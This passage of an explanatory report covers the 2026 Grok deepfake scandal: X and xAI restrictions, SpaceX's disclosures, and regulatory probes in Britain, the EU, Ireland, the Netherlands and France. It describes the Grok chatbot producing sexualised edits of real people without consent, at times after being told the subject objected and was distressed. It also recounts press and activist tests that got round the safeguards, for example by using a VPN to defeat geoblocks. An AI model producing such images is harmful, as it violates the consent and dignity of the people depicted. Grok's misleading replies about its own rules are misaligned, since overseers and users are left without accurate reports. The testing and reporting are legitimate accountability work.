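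The Record found it unclear what X was preventing everywhere and what it was only geoblocking. The Associated Press reported that Grok would not make such edits where they are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* instead reads the announcement as blocking these edits through the Grok account in every country, and blocking the generation of new images of this kind where they are illegal. That reading fits the wording better, because X mentioned jurisdictions only in relation to generating images.

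Editing starts from a photograph, while a user can have a picture generated from a description alone. A private individual is at risk mainly from editing, since an image model is unlikely to reproduce her face from a description. An actress is at risk from both, and under the announcement X would still permit newly generated pictures of her in underwear wherever it judged them lawful.

As worded, X's ban on editing covered the Grok account but not standalone Grok. The geoblock depends on where the user is, not where the person depicted is, so a woman whose own country forbids such pictures is not protected from users elsewhere. X would also have to decide which countries' laws cover images of people in bikinis, a question Canadian legislators were still debating in April.

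The Decoder reports that X kept image generation limited to paying subscribers and said it would report to the police any accounts seeking sexualised material of minors. X acted on the same day that California announced an investigation, after weeks of what Huo, in *Elon Musk's X to block AI chatbot Grok from making explicit images*, called "mostly ignoring and mocking critics".

Apple also privately warned xAI in January that it would remove the Grok app from its App Store unless the company stopped the sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter from Apple to US senators that NBC News obtained in April (MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Removal would have cut Grok off from new iPhone users everywhere, which few governments could have threatened to do. Apple rejected xAI's first update as inadequate and approved a later one (The Next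 Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*). So xAI changed the standalone app too, at least enough to satisfy Apple, though it is unclear which of the January changes it made for that reason.

### Imagine becomes a paid product

The Imagine tool in standalone Grok stayed free until about 18 to 20 March. *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*, an article on the Israeli technology site CTech, places the change in the 48 hours before users' posts of 20 March. Free users were then told to subscribe. Paying users complained that xAI had cut their allowances too, some claiming by up to 80%.

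xAI made no official announcement, and Grok again filled the gap. In replies on X it blamed "high demand", called a problem with subscribers' video quotas a "glitch" and promised a "compensation review". By 23 March an xAI employee had confirmed that Imagine would be for paying users only "in the near term", according to a post quoted in LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*. SuperGrok is xAI's own subscription, separate from X's. The loss of free access was therefore a decision, whatever had happened to the quotas.

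The company attributed the change to growth in the number of users. Some Reddit users suspected that it was a response to deepfakes and lawsuits, and the timing gives them slight support, because the Tennessee teenagers had sued on 16 March. But video generation uses a lot of computing power, and according to LatestLY, Musk had earlier described the free access as temporary. A shortage of capacity also explains the cuts for paying users better than safety does, since those users had already given their card details. Whatever the motive, the change meant that xAI had a payment record for users of the part of Grok that produced the most explicit material, more than two months after it had introduced the same requirement for public replies.

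Musk also gave a rule for Imagine in March, quoted by PC Gamer: "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." R-rated films may contain nudity, and American cinemas admit under-17s to them only with an adult. The rule is at least clear for invented characters, but it does not address consent, because actors in R-rated films have agreed to their scenes, unlike a woman whose photograph somebody uploads.

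After NBC published Apple's letter in April, X's Safety account said that xAI bans explicit deepfakes and uses real-time monitoring, prompt filters and frequent model updates, according to Particle.news' *Apple Quietly Threatened to Pull Musk’s Grok From App Store*, a summary of press coverage. xAI applies these measures to its own product, whereas in its January warning X had described only what it would do to users. NBC reported at the same time, however, that some requests still got through.

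### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, used a different tone when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a draft prospectus that Reuters described in *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), the company disclosed "allegations that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images" and sexualised content representing children. Without conceding the allegations, it warned that governments might act against it and that it could suffer "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

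In the version published in May, SpaceX went further, telling investors that offering features such as Spicy mode could itself increase the chance of enforcement, lawsuits and claims of harm. PC Gamer also quotes the company as saying that the allegations about minors were under investigation in the United States and abroad. Musk had promised in January that xAI fixes bugs immediately, but in an amended filing of 1 June, SpaceX cautioned that "we may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise, and that it may lack insight into or control over how third parties use its AI. It also said that it relies on Section 230 and the DSA for protection against liability. The American plaintiffs will probably have to overcome Section 230.

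*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that as of December 2025 SpaceX had reserved $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. SpaceX's first quarterly report, on 4 August, gave a figure of $354 million for losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists privacy and patent disputes alongside the deepfake cases. Neither total is an estimate of what the images will cost, and the reserve may have fallen only because SpaceX had paid or settled other claims. In the London case brought by Jess Asato, xAI was still denying liability in November.

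## Tests of whether the restrictions worked

On 14 January, the day X announced its restrictions, Musk posted a challenge: "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" (TechSpot, 2026). Within a day, reporters and campaigners had again got Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly through standalone Grok and the private chat on X. By then, the public Grok account, where the scandal began, was much harder to misuse.

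Researchers who test Grok control the conditions, whereas those who counted its images had to take whatever strangers had requested. Testers choose the photograph, the wording of the request and whether to use a free or paying account, and they know which country the device appears to be in. They also see the refusals, so they can calculate a compliance rate, and they can try private ways of using Grok that outsiders can't sample. They create no new victim if they use a photograph of someone who has agreed to the test.

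But testers go looking for failures, and they make few requests. One successful attempt proves that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users, who want different pictures, word their requests differently and may try again after a refusal or copy a method from a forum. A run of refusals proves even less, because a chatbot that turned down 55 requests out of 55 could still fail about 5% of the time. At the volume of requests Grok received in early January, that rate would have meant thousands of pictures a day.

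### Tests in January

NBC News ran one of the earliest tests on 9 January, the day the Grok account began turning away people who did not pay. Its article *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* describes how reporters used a series of photographs of a clothed person who had agreed to take part. The standalone app would still, for free, put that person in a more revealing swimsuit and in sexualised settings. The private Grok tab on X also still altered people's clothing, but the public account seemed to have largely stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people.

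That last observation came five days before X announced any such block, and it matches what xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. According to the Commissioner's report under the country's private-sector privacy law, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI said it had blocked these requests on the public account on 8 January and had applied the same measures to the chat on X and to standalone Grok, for every user, on 14 January.

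Tests over the next two weeks contradict the second part of that statement, or at least show that the measures were weak. Matthews (2026) reports in The Washington Times that on 15 January, staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in photographs and put Musk in a bikini. TechSpot adds that they did this in Britain with free accounts. Bouchaud, of AI Forensics, uploaded a photograph of a person to Imagine and got back an image of them in a bikini. He could also still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok's website.

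Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for parents, tested Grok on the same day with a free account. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that revealing deepfakes were "relatively easy" to get. The test was part of a review begun in November, in which staff used accounts for people aged 13 to 17. They avoided sophisticated ways round the safeguards because most teenagers would not know them. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary use than an expert's would be, although the group does not say how many requests it made.

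Video was another gap, as X's announcement of 14 January had concerned images. On 16 January the Guardian reported that it had used photographs of fully clothed women to make short clips of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper could also post such material on X, where anyone with an account could see it within seconds. A Dutch court later quoted the article.

On 26 January, CBS News tested Grok on X and in the standalone app, using a photograph of one of its reporters, who had consented. *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Grok produced pictures of the reporter in a transparent bikini on both. The team used a device in Britain, then a virtual private network to appear to be in Belgium and the United States, and Grok complied each time. X had promised to geoblock such pictures on its network where they were illegal, and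 TechSpot names Britain as one of the places where it did so. The British result on X was therefore a failure of a restriction the company had announced. The announcement did not mention standalone Grok, so the result in the app was not a failure of that restriction.

Grok told CBS News that it did not know who was in the photograph and so treated the edit as fiction. Like Grok's January "apology", this answer is poor evidence of xAI's actual rules. But Grok did make the edit without confirming that the person had consented, and xAI acknowledged to the Canadian regulator that it had no process for checking consent.

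The safeguards may also have worked better for women than for men. In a later test, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok did so in the app, in the chat on X and on the website, where he did not need an account. xAI may have built its filters around the requests that had caused the outcry, most of which targeted women. Such filters would miss some requests, since users targeted men too.

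### Reuters' trial

Reuters published the most informative figures. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also invented stories in which the subject was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. The full story is in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

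Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round on 27 and 28 January. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds, and the drop is too small to show that they had. If Grok's behaviour had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate attempts would.

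In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Reuters does not say how many unsuccessful requests carried the same warnings, so the figures show that warnings often failed to stop Grok, but not whether they made it less likely to comply. In one exchange, a reporter said that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent. Grok supplied the pictures, and kept supplying them after the reporter said the man had seen them and was crying.

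Across the two rounds, 24 requests failed, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it did not answer, gave a generic error or returned pictures of different people who seemed to be invented. Some of those failures may have been technical faults, in which case the two percentages understate how often Grok would comply.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their trial doesn't show how Grok would have handled the requests most likely to break American law. They also tested the chatbot in private. Reuters found that the public account was producing far fewer sexualised images than before, which agrees with what Conger and colleagues saw in late January.

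This finding comes from Reuters, not from Ofcom, the British regulator. Ofcom was investigating X at the time, but it told Reuters only that the investigation was continuing. Ofcom (2026) published an update on 3 February about the next steps in that investigation and the limits of the Online Safety Act. It had not yet announced its own research on Grok.

### A Dutch test and xAI's attempt to repeat it

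The best-documented dispute over a test took place in the Netherlands, where Offlimits, a foundation that works against online sexual abuse, was seeking a court order against xAI and X. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that the companies "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people or CSAM. They said that "stringent technical safeguards" on pictures of real people in revealing clothes had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. CBS News and Reuters had both obtained such pictures from Grok after that date.

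Three days after the letter, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking whether he consented. Offlimits wrote that such material was still easy to generate with free and paid accounts. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), which granted the order on 26 March, sets out both sides' evidence.

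The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok had refused them. The judge rightly found this insufficient. A language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, and xAI could have tightened its filters after learning of the test. The companies also said they had tested Grok within X, while Offlimits said it had used Grok accounts, so the later refusals do not rule out Offlimits' earlier success.

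The judge found other weaknesses in the companies' position. Their lawyers claimed that the safeguards made it impossible to generate CSAM, but also argued that no company could technically guarantee complete compliance. Their list of protected services covered the public account, the chat on X and the website, but seemed to leave out the standalone app.

They had also not tested requests that specified a child's age, because the law prohibits it. Outside testers face the same problem. A reporter can test bikini requests on a photograph of herself, but nobody can lawfully run the equivalent test for child sexual abuse material, even with a willing child. Public tests therefore cover the most serious kind of failure least. Offlimits submitted a sexualised picture of an invented girl who it thought was about 14. The judge could not establish that she was a minor, but still thought the picture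 cast doubt on the safeguards.

Offlimits, a party to a lawsuit, chose its own evidence, a handful of successful attempts to make the pictures. They were enough to answer a claim that the pictures could not be made at all, but they don't show how often the restrictions failed. For the public account, the Delft study offers better evidence that the problem persisted, since its researchers were still finding cases in late March.

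### The companies' own figures

xAI and X are in the best position to measure how often the restrictions fail, because they can see every request. In March, X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator replied that it was unclear what total X had halved. The figure is also surprisingly modest, since AI Forensics had measured a much steeper fall on the public account by mid-January. X was presumably counting something narrower, but without a definition or a starting number its claim can't be checked.

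xAI supplied no figures on whether its measures worked in standalone Grok. It described further safeguards, including better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and said it was developing a system that would take more account of a request's context. Imagine was behind a paywall, but xAI said that people who did not pay could still make a limited number of pictures in the chat tab.

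In June the regulator concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. This is weaker than a finding that the safeguards had failed. The regulator relied on the companies' written submissions and on public sources, and did not report any test of its own. The companies agreed to an annual independent audit that will include statistics on effectiveness. If the auditor or the regulator publishes those statistics, outsiders may learn how often Grok fails in ordinary use.

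### WIRED's findings in June

NBC reported in April that some requests still got through. In June, WIRED published a new investigation, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The investigation mainly reviewed material that users had already made. The reporters went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent, including some of celebrities and a politician. Some were obviously synthetic and others were highly photorealistic. One video, shared on X, showed Ashley St. Clair dancing in a bikini.

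Grok's website does not show when users made something, so part of this collection could predate the January restrictions. Some of the links had appeared on X only days before WIRED found them, which suggests but does not prove recent use. The review shows that xAI was still hosting the material. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the images and videos disappeared from the site soon afterwards.

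Researchers also told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation, which is useful evidence because these users had no reason to flatter xAI. Henry Ajder, the deepfake specialist who had criticised the January paywall, accepted that the companies might have made changes, but thought they had still not brought Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools.

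### Ofcom's behavioural audit

Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok on 17 February, according to an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In a behavioural audit, investigators use a service as its customers would and record what it does, so they don't have to rely on the company's description of its safeguards. A regulator can run such a test over weeks and with several accounts, which reporters can't easily do.

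Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it updates as research projects begin, outlines research planned for February and March 2026. Ofcom's own researchers were to observe how X and "Grok on X" functioned, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed and keeping contact with other users to a minimum. The research was meant to support Ofcom's investigation, opened on 12 January, into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act.

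The notice does not specify how many accounts the researchers would use, whether any would be paid, or whether they would ask Grok for sexualised pictures. It also does not mention standalone Grok, where most of the successful tests took place. Even a thorough audit on these terms could find that X had fixed the public account even if the app still produced the same images.

Ofcom's page, last updated on 24 August, gives no audit results. Ofcom may be withholding them as evidence for the investigation. It also announces on the page research for the summer and autumn on what X shows to children's accounts, which is separate from both the audit and the Grok investigation.

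### How ChatGPT, Gemini and other systems responded

ChatGPT, made by Altman's own company, did far better than Grok on the requests Reuters used. The reporters gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its tools.

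In June, WIRED tried requests for sexualised scenes on several of Grok's rivals. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini blocked one but produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, a theme WIRED had found in material on Grok's website. Grok was therefore not the only large chatbot with a gap in its safeguards, even after months of publicity. Google declined to comment.

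ChatGPT and Gemini had looked considerably worse a month before Altman's post. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays WIRED's finding that people were using both chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Reddit users were trading methods for getting such edits from Gemini. One posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone did. Reddit removed the request and the picture after WIRED pointed them out, and banned the forum. In its own limited tests, WIRED found that basic requests in plain English could produce the same kind of image.

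OpenAI replied that it had loosened some guardrails earlier in 2025 for adult bodies in non-sexual situations. It said its policy forbade altering another person's likeness without consent, and that it acted against people who made explicit deepfakes, including by banning their accounts. The looser guardrails may help explain what WIRED found, since a picture of an adult in a swimsuit is not necessarily sexual. Like X's warning of 3 January, banning users afterwards puts the responsibility on the person making the request.

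Google told WIRED that its policies prohibited "sexually explicit content". Many bikini pictures would not fit that description, and they arguably did not violate xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses either.

The December and January results may be compatible. Reuters' reporters told the chatbots that the subjects had not consented, an obvious reason to refuse, while WIRED's requests in December were apparently plainer. ChatGPT could have refused every request from Reuters and still complied when a user said nothing about consent. OpenAI and Google may also have tightened their safeguards between the two tests. Reuters' comparison is therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT refused when told explicitly that the subject had not consented, while Grok often complied. It is weaker evidence of how they handled ordinary requests for a bikini picture.

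On 9 January, Musk himself drew attention to rivals' failings by sharing pictures of Keir Starmer in a bikini, which users said they had made with competing AI systems, NBC News reports. Nobody appears to have confirmed which systems they used, but WIRED's December findings make their claim plausible. ChatGPT and Gemini may no longer produce such images, since both refused NPR's bikini request in July, though a single attempt is weak evidence.

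## Investigations in Britain and the European Union

When Altman posted his remark on 20 January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom had been formally investigating X for eight days, and prosecutors in Paris were also looking into the images. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok but did not open a case about the chatbot until 26 January. Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations in February.

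These authorities enforce different laws, so they are investigating different questions about the images. None appears to have imposed a penalty over the images by early December.

| Authority | Legal question | Opened | Position on 20 January | Latest known stage | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Did X do enough about illegal content under the Online Safety Act? | 12 January | Formal investigation | Gathering evidence; no provisional notice by early December | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
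| Information Commissioner's Office (Britain) | Did X and xAI handle personal data lawfully? | 3 February | Had asked both companies for information | No decision reported | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| European Commission | Did X assess and reduce the risks of putting Grok on its network, as the DSA requires? | 26 January | Order to keep documents | No preliminary findings reported by early December | 6% of worldwide turnover |
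| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Did X comply with EU data protection law? | February | Not yet open | No decision reported | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Paris prosecutors | Did anyone commit a crime? | Took up the images in January | Criminal investigation | Still investigating in April | Depends on any charges |

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X and xAI both replied in time, according to Ofcom (2026), and the regulator opened its investigation on Monday 12 January. The investigation concerns the company that provides X, not xAI.

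Ofcom does not rule on individual posts or tell platforms to delete them. It has to decide whether X took the precautions that the Online Safety Act requires. When it opened the case, it listed these duties among those it would examine:

- to assess the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, and to update that assessment before making any significant change to the service;
- to take appropriate steps to stop people seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM;
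- to take illegal content down quickly after becoming aware of it;
- to assess the risks to children who use the service, and to keep them from seeing pornography by checking users' ages.

The duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025, nine months before X let people use Grok to edit photographs already on the network. The duty to update the risk assessment may therefore be the easiest to test. Ofcom would need to establish that the editing feature was a significant change and that X had not properly assessed it beforehand. It would not need to establish how many of the resulting pictures were illegal.

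Proving that X failed to keep illegal content off its network is harder. The Act requires only proportionate measures, and many of the pictures showed adults in bikinis. Ofcom wrote only that the images "may amount to" intimate image abuse or CSAM.

On 15 January, after X announced its restrictions, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but said its investigation would continue. Ofcom still held that position when Altman posted. The restrictions could not settle the case, because Ofcom was also examining what X had done before the surge.

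If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X and order it to fix the problem. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. The ban on X that Keir Starmer had raised would therefore require Ofcom to persuade a court that a block was proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. In February, Ofcom said the bar for such orders was high and it was unlikely to seek them routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

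In May, X agreed with Ofcom to deal better with illegal hate and terrorist content that British users report. Ofcom confirmed that this agreement had no bearing on the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

### The October decision

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. Its updated case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), describes a weakness Ofcom had found in how X kept children away from pornography. Accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could open pornographic posts that were supposed to be behind an age check. Ofcom said this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it.

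Ofcom then set aside the duties concerning children as users: the children's risk assessment, the measures to protect children from harmful content, and the rules on reporting and complaints about such content. It made no finding on whether X had complied with these duties and said it might return to them if new information came to light.

Ofcom is still investigating pictures that sexualise children and meet the legal definition of CSAM, which are illegal content whoever sees them. The duties it set aside concern what children can see on X. Ofcom is also still examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content and how it handles reports and complaints about such content.

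Ofcom said that narrowing the case would help it move in "a timely and efficient way", and that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. In early December it still listed the case as open and had published neither that update nor a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its evidence and its view that X had broken the law. X must have a chance to respond to such a notice before Ofcom decides, so a final decision in 2026 is very unlikely. Ofcom has not published the results of its behavioural audit of X and Grok either.

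In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. X will have to meet these tighter demands from now on, but they do not determine whether it complied with the law in January.

### Why standalone Grok fell outside the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, search services, and services that publish pornography. X belongs to the first group. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that a platform has the same duties for content its users share whether a person or an algorithm made it. X's duties therefore applied when the Grok account posted a picture in a public thread.

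A person using standalone Grok usually gets the picture privately, which affects whether the Act covers it. Ofcom explained on 3 February that a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Many chatbots do not meet all three conditions, but the Act still does not cover everything they produce. If a chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet, the Act generally covers it only if it is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

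Even when the picture is pornographic, the company's duty is to keep children from seeing it, which does not require asking whether the person pictured consented. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok.

In practice, Ofcom's powers would depend on where a picture appeared, even if the same company's model had produced it from the same request. The law covered standalone Grok least, although the evidence suggests that the most explicit material came from there. If a user then posted a picture from standalone Grok on X, X would have duties concerning the post, but xAI would still have none concerning how the picture was made.

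In February, Ofcom said it was not investigating xAI "at this time", but was still demanding answers about the risks and considering a case under the rules on age checks for pornography. Such a case might keep children from using Imagine to make sexual content, but it would not stop an adult from making a nude picture of a colleague. Digital Policy Alert overstates the February statement by summarising it as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

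Ofcom also did not discuss in its statement the public links on Grok's website that let people show others what they had made. WIRED found sexualised pictures of real women through these links. If Ofcom treated the links as a way of sharing content with other users, part of standalone Grok might fall within the Act after all.

### The offence of creating an image

At the time of the surge, British law already prohibited sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. It was also illegal to possess intimate or sexual images of anyone under 18, real or artificial. But making a fake intimate image of an adult was not in itself an offence. On the day Ofcom opened its case, the government said it would bring a law against this into force, and from 6 February it was a crime to create such an image or ask for one.

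The ban on requesting images matters for Grok because when a user asked for a picture publicly, the Grok account posted it, so the user could argue that he had not shared anything himself. Under the new offence, the request alone can be a crime. The offence also covers a picture that never leaves the user's phone, which the law on sharing did not.

However, criminal law does not normally apply to earlier conduct, so users who made pictures of adults during the surge committed this offence only if they did it again after 6 February. The offence is aimed mainly at the person who wants the picture, so it helps the police pursue users of standalone Grok but does not help Ofcom pursue xAI. Simmons & Simmons report that ministers also planned to criminalise the supply of nudification tools, which would put responsibility on the companies that build them. Depending on its wording, a law against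 tools designed to undress people could fail to cover a general chatbot such as Grok.

### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, can investigate both parts of Grok. It asked X and xAI for information in early January and opened a formal investigation of both companies on 3 February. According to Ofcom's statement of the same day, the investigation covers Grok's development as well as its use. The Office is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and had safeguards against the use of that data to make harmful manipulated images.

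A photograph of an identifiable person is generally personal data, whatever the person is wearing. The Commissioner therefore does not need to show that anybody shared the altered picture, or that it meets the definition of an intimate image. This makes data protection law better suited to bikini edits than the criminal law or the Online Safety Act, and Jess Asato's lawyers are relying on it for the same reason in her civil claim against xAI. But enforcement is slow because the Commissioner, like the courts, has to establish what the companies did with the data. No decision appears to have followed in the first ten months.

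### What the European Commission did in January

The European Commission condemned the pictures before it had opened any case. On 5 January a spokesperson said, "This is not 'spicy'. This is illegal." On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and its handling of illegal content. An EU spokesperson said the order did not signal a new formal investigation.

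Such an order preserves evidence and is not an accusation. It was the only step the Commission had taken under the DSA over the images when Altman posted his remark. It expires on 31 December unless the Commission has extended it, and the case is still undecided.

The European Commission began its formal investigation on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. X also had to send the Commission a separate risk report before introducing any Grok function with a "critical impact" on those risks. Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) places the first duty under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

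SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), from a British society for technology lawyers, notes that X had been adding Grok functions in various ways since 2024. X could therefore argue that no single function was important enough to require a separate report. That argument is weak for the December editing feature, because people had reportedly been using Grok to undress women in pictures since May 2025, so X could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

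On the same day, the Commission widened a separate investigation, opened in December 2023, into how X chooses which posts to show people, including its switch to a system based on Grok. That investigation has little connection to the images beyond the Grok name. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation".

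The DSA case is broader in one respect than Ofcom's remaining case, which depends on illegal content. Under the DSA, X had to assess the risks of illegal content and also of negative effects relating to gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission could therefore find that X neglected the risk of mass bikini edits without first proving that such edits were illegal in any member state.

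### Whether preliminary findings exist

In January the Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", as its reason for opening the case and not as a conclusion. If the evidence supports it, the next step is preliminary findings, which set out why the Commission believes a company has broken the law. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, explains that the company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and that a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission can issue a decision and a fine only after these steps.

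There appear to be no preliminary findings against X over Grok. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes findings against Meta, TikTok and four pornography sites, but none against X over the images. On 3 December, Vergnolle still referred to the investigation's outcome as a future event.

Ten months without findings is not slow by the Commission's standards. It published its findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening those proceedings in April 2024. But Sarah K describes children's safety as a clear priority for the Commission this year, and the Grok case seems to fall clearly within that priority.

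The EU has fined X under the DSA for transparency breaches, but not over the images. It imposed the €120 million penalty in December 2025, just before the surge. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the breaches included a poor archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers effective access to public data. The second breach is relevant to Grok because X also refused data to Fontana and colleagues.

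In July the Commission accepted the measures X proposed to correct these breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). X is also trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government supports the company. Vergnolle writes that European regulators are under intense American pressure to enforce the DSA less. This pressure may make the Commission more cautious about Grok, but nobody has shown that it has delayed the case.

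### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

Very large platforms have to report every year on the systemic risks they create. X has published three of these reports without assessing Grok in any of them. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical connections between X and Grok and drew on corporate law to distinguish three variants of the chatbot. She concludes that X should legally have assessed Grok, because it is either part of X's own service or a system related to that service.

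The argument is very strong for the Grok account and the "Edit image" button, because people used both on X itself. It is weaker for standalone Grok, because X could reply that a separate app with its own users is not a risk of the social network, even though one group owned both. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot leave out services they have integrated. The Commission's January announcement mentions only the functions that X brought onto its network, so the investigation may end without deciding whether the app counts.

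Vergnolle also criticises what X did report. X wrote mostly about minors as users, and how it checked their ages and controlled their access. This approach missed the danger that Grok created, because someone can sexualise a child's photograph even if the child has no X account. In one report X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". X may have meant the risk left over after its controls, but those controls relied heavily on recognising known images, and Grok made new ones.

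Vergnolle calls the Grok case a test because child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the content whose illegality is least in doubt. She gives a figure of at least 23,000 CSAM images, but this is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images of apparent children, not a count of CSAM. The mistake does not undermine her main argument, because X had to assess the risk of such material regardless of how many images there turned out to be. She does not quote a response from X.

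### Ireland and the Netherlands

X has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads oversight of its compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The commission opened an inquiry into the Grok images in February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built data protection into the design of its service, and assessed the likely effects beforehand. The DSA case raises a similar question about prior assessment, but the GDPR applies to companies of every size.

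Hendrix and Jahangir cite a report that Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, broke with other members of his government by holding users responsible rather than X. The Irish media regulator said it was working through the European Commission. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, said he would consult the attorney general, and police were investigating images made with Grok. In February X declined to appear before a parliamentary committee on the regulation of online platforms, although Meta, Google and TikTok had agreed to.

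The Amsterdam District Court acted faster than any regulator, though it was hearing a civil lawsuit rather than conducting an official investigation. Offlimits won its order against xAI and X on 26 March, two months after the Commission opened its case. The court was quick partly because the judge only had to decide whether the evidence justified an interim order, not whether the companies had broken the law throughout the surge. But the court covered the creation of images as well as their publication, which Ofcom could not do for standalone Grok.

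### The criminal investigation in France

French ministers reported Grok's pictures to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal", and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the DSA. The Paris prosecutors' office confirmed the same day that the authorities would investigate. It was already investigating X on suspicion of manipulating its algorithms and fraudulently extracting data. That investigation grew to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

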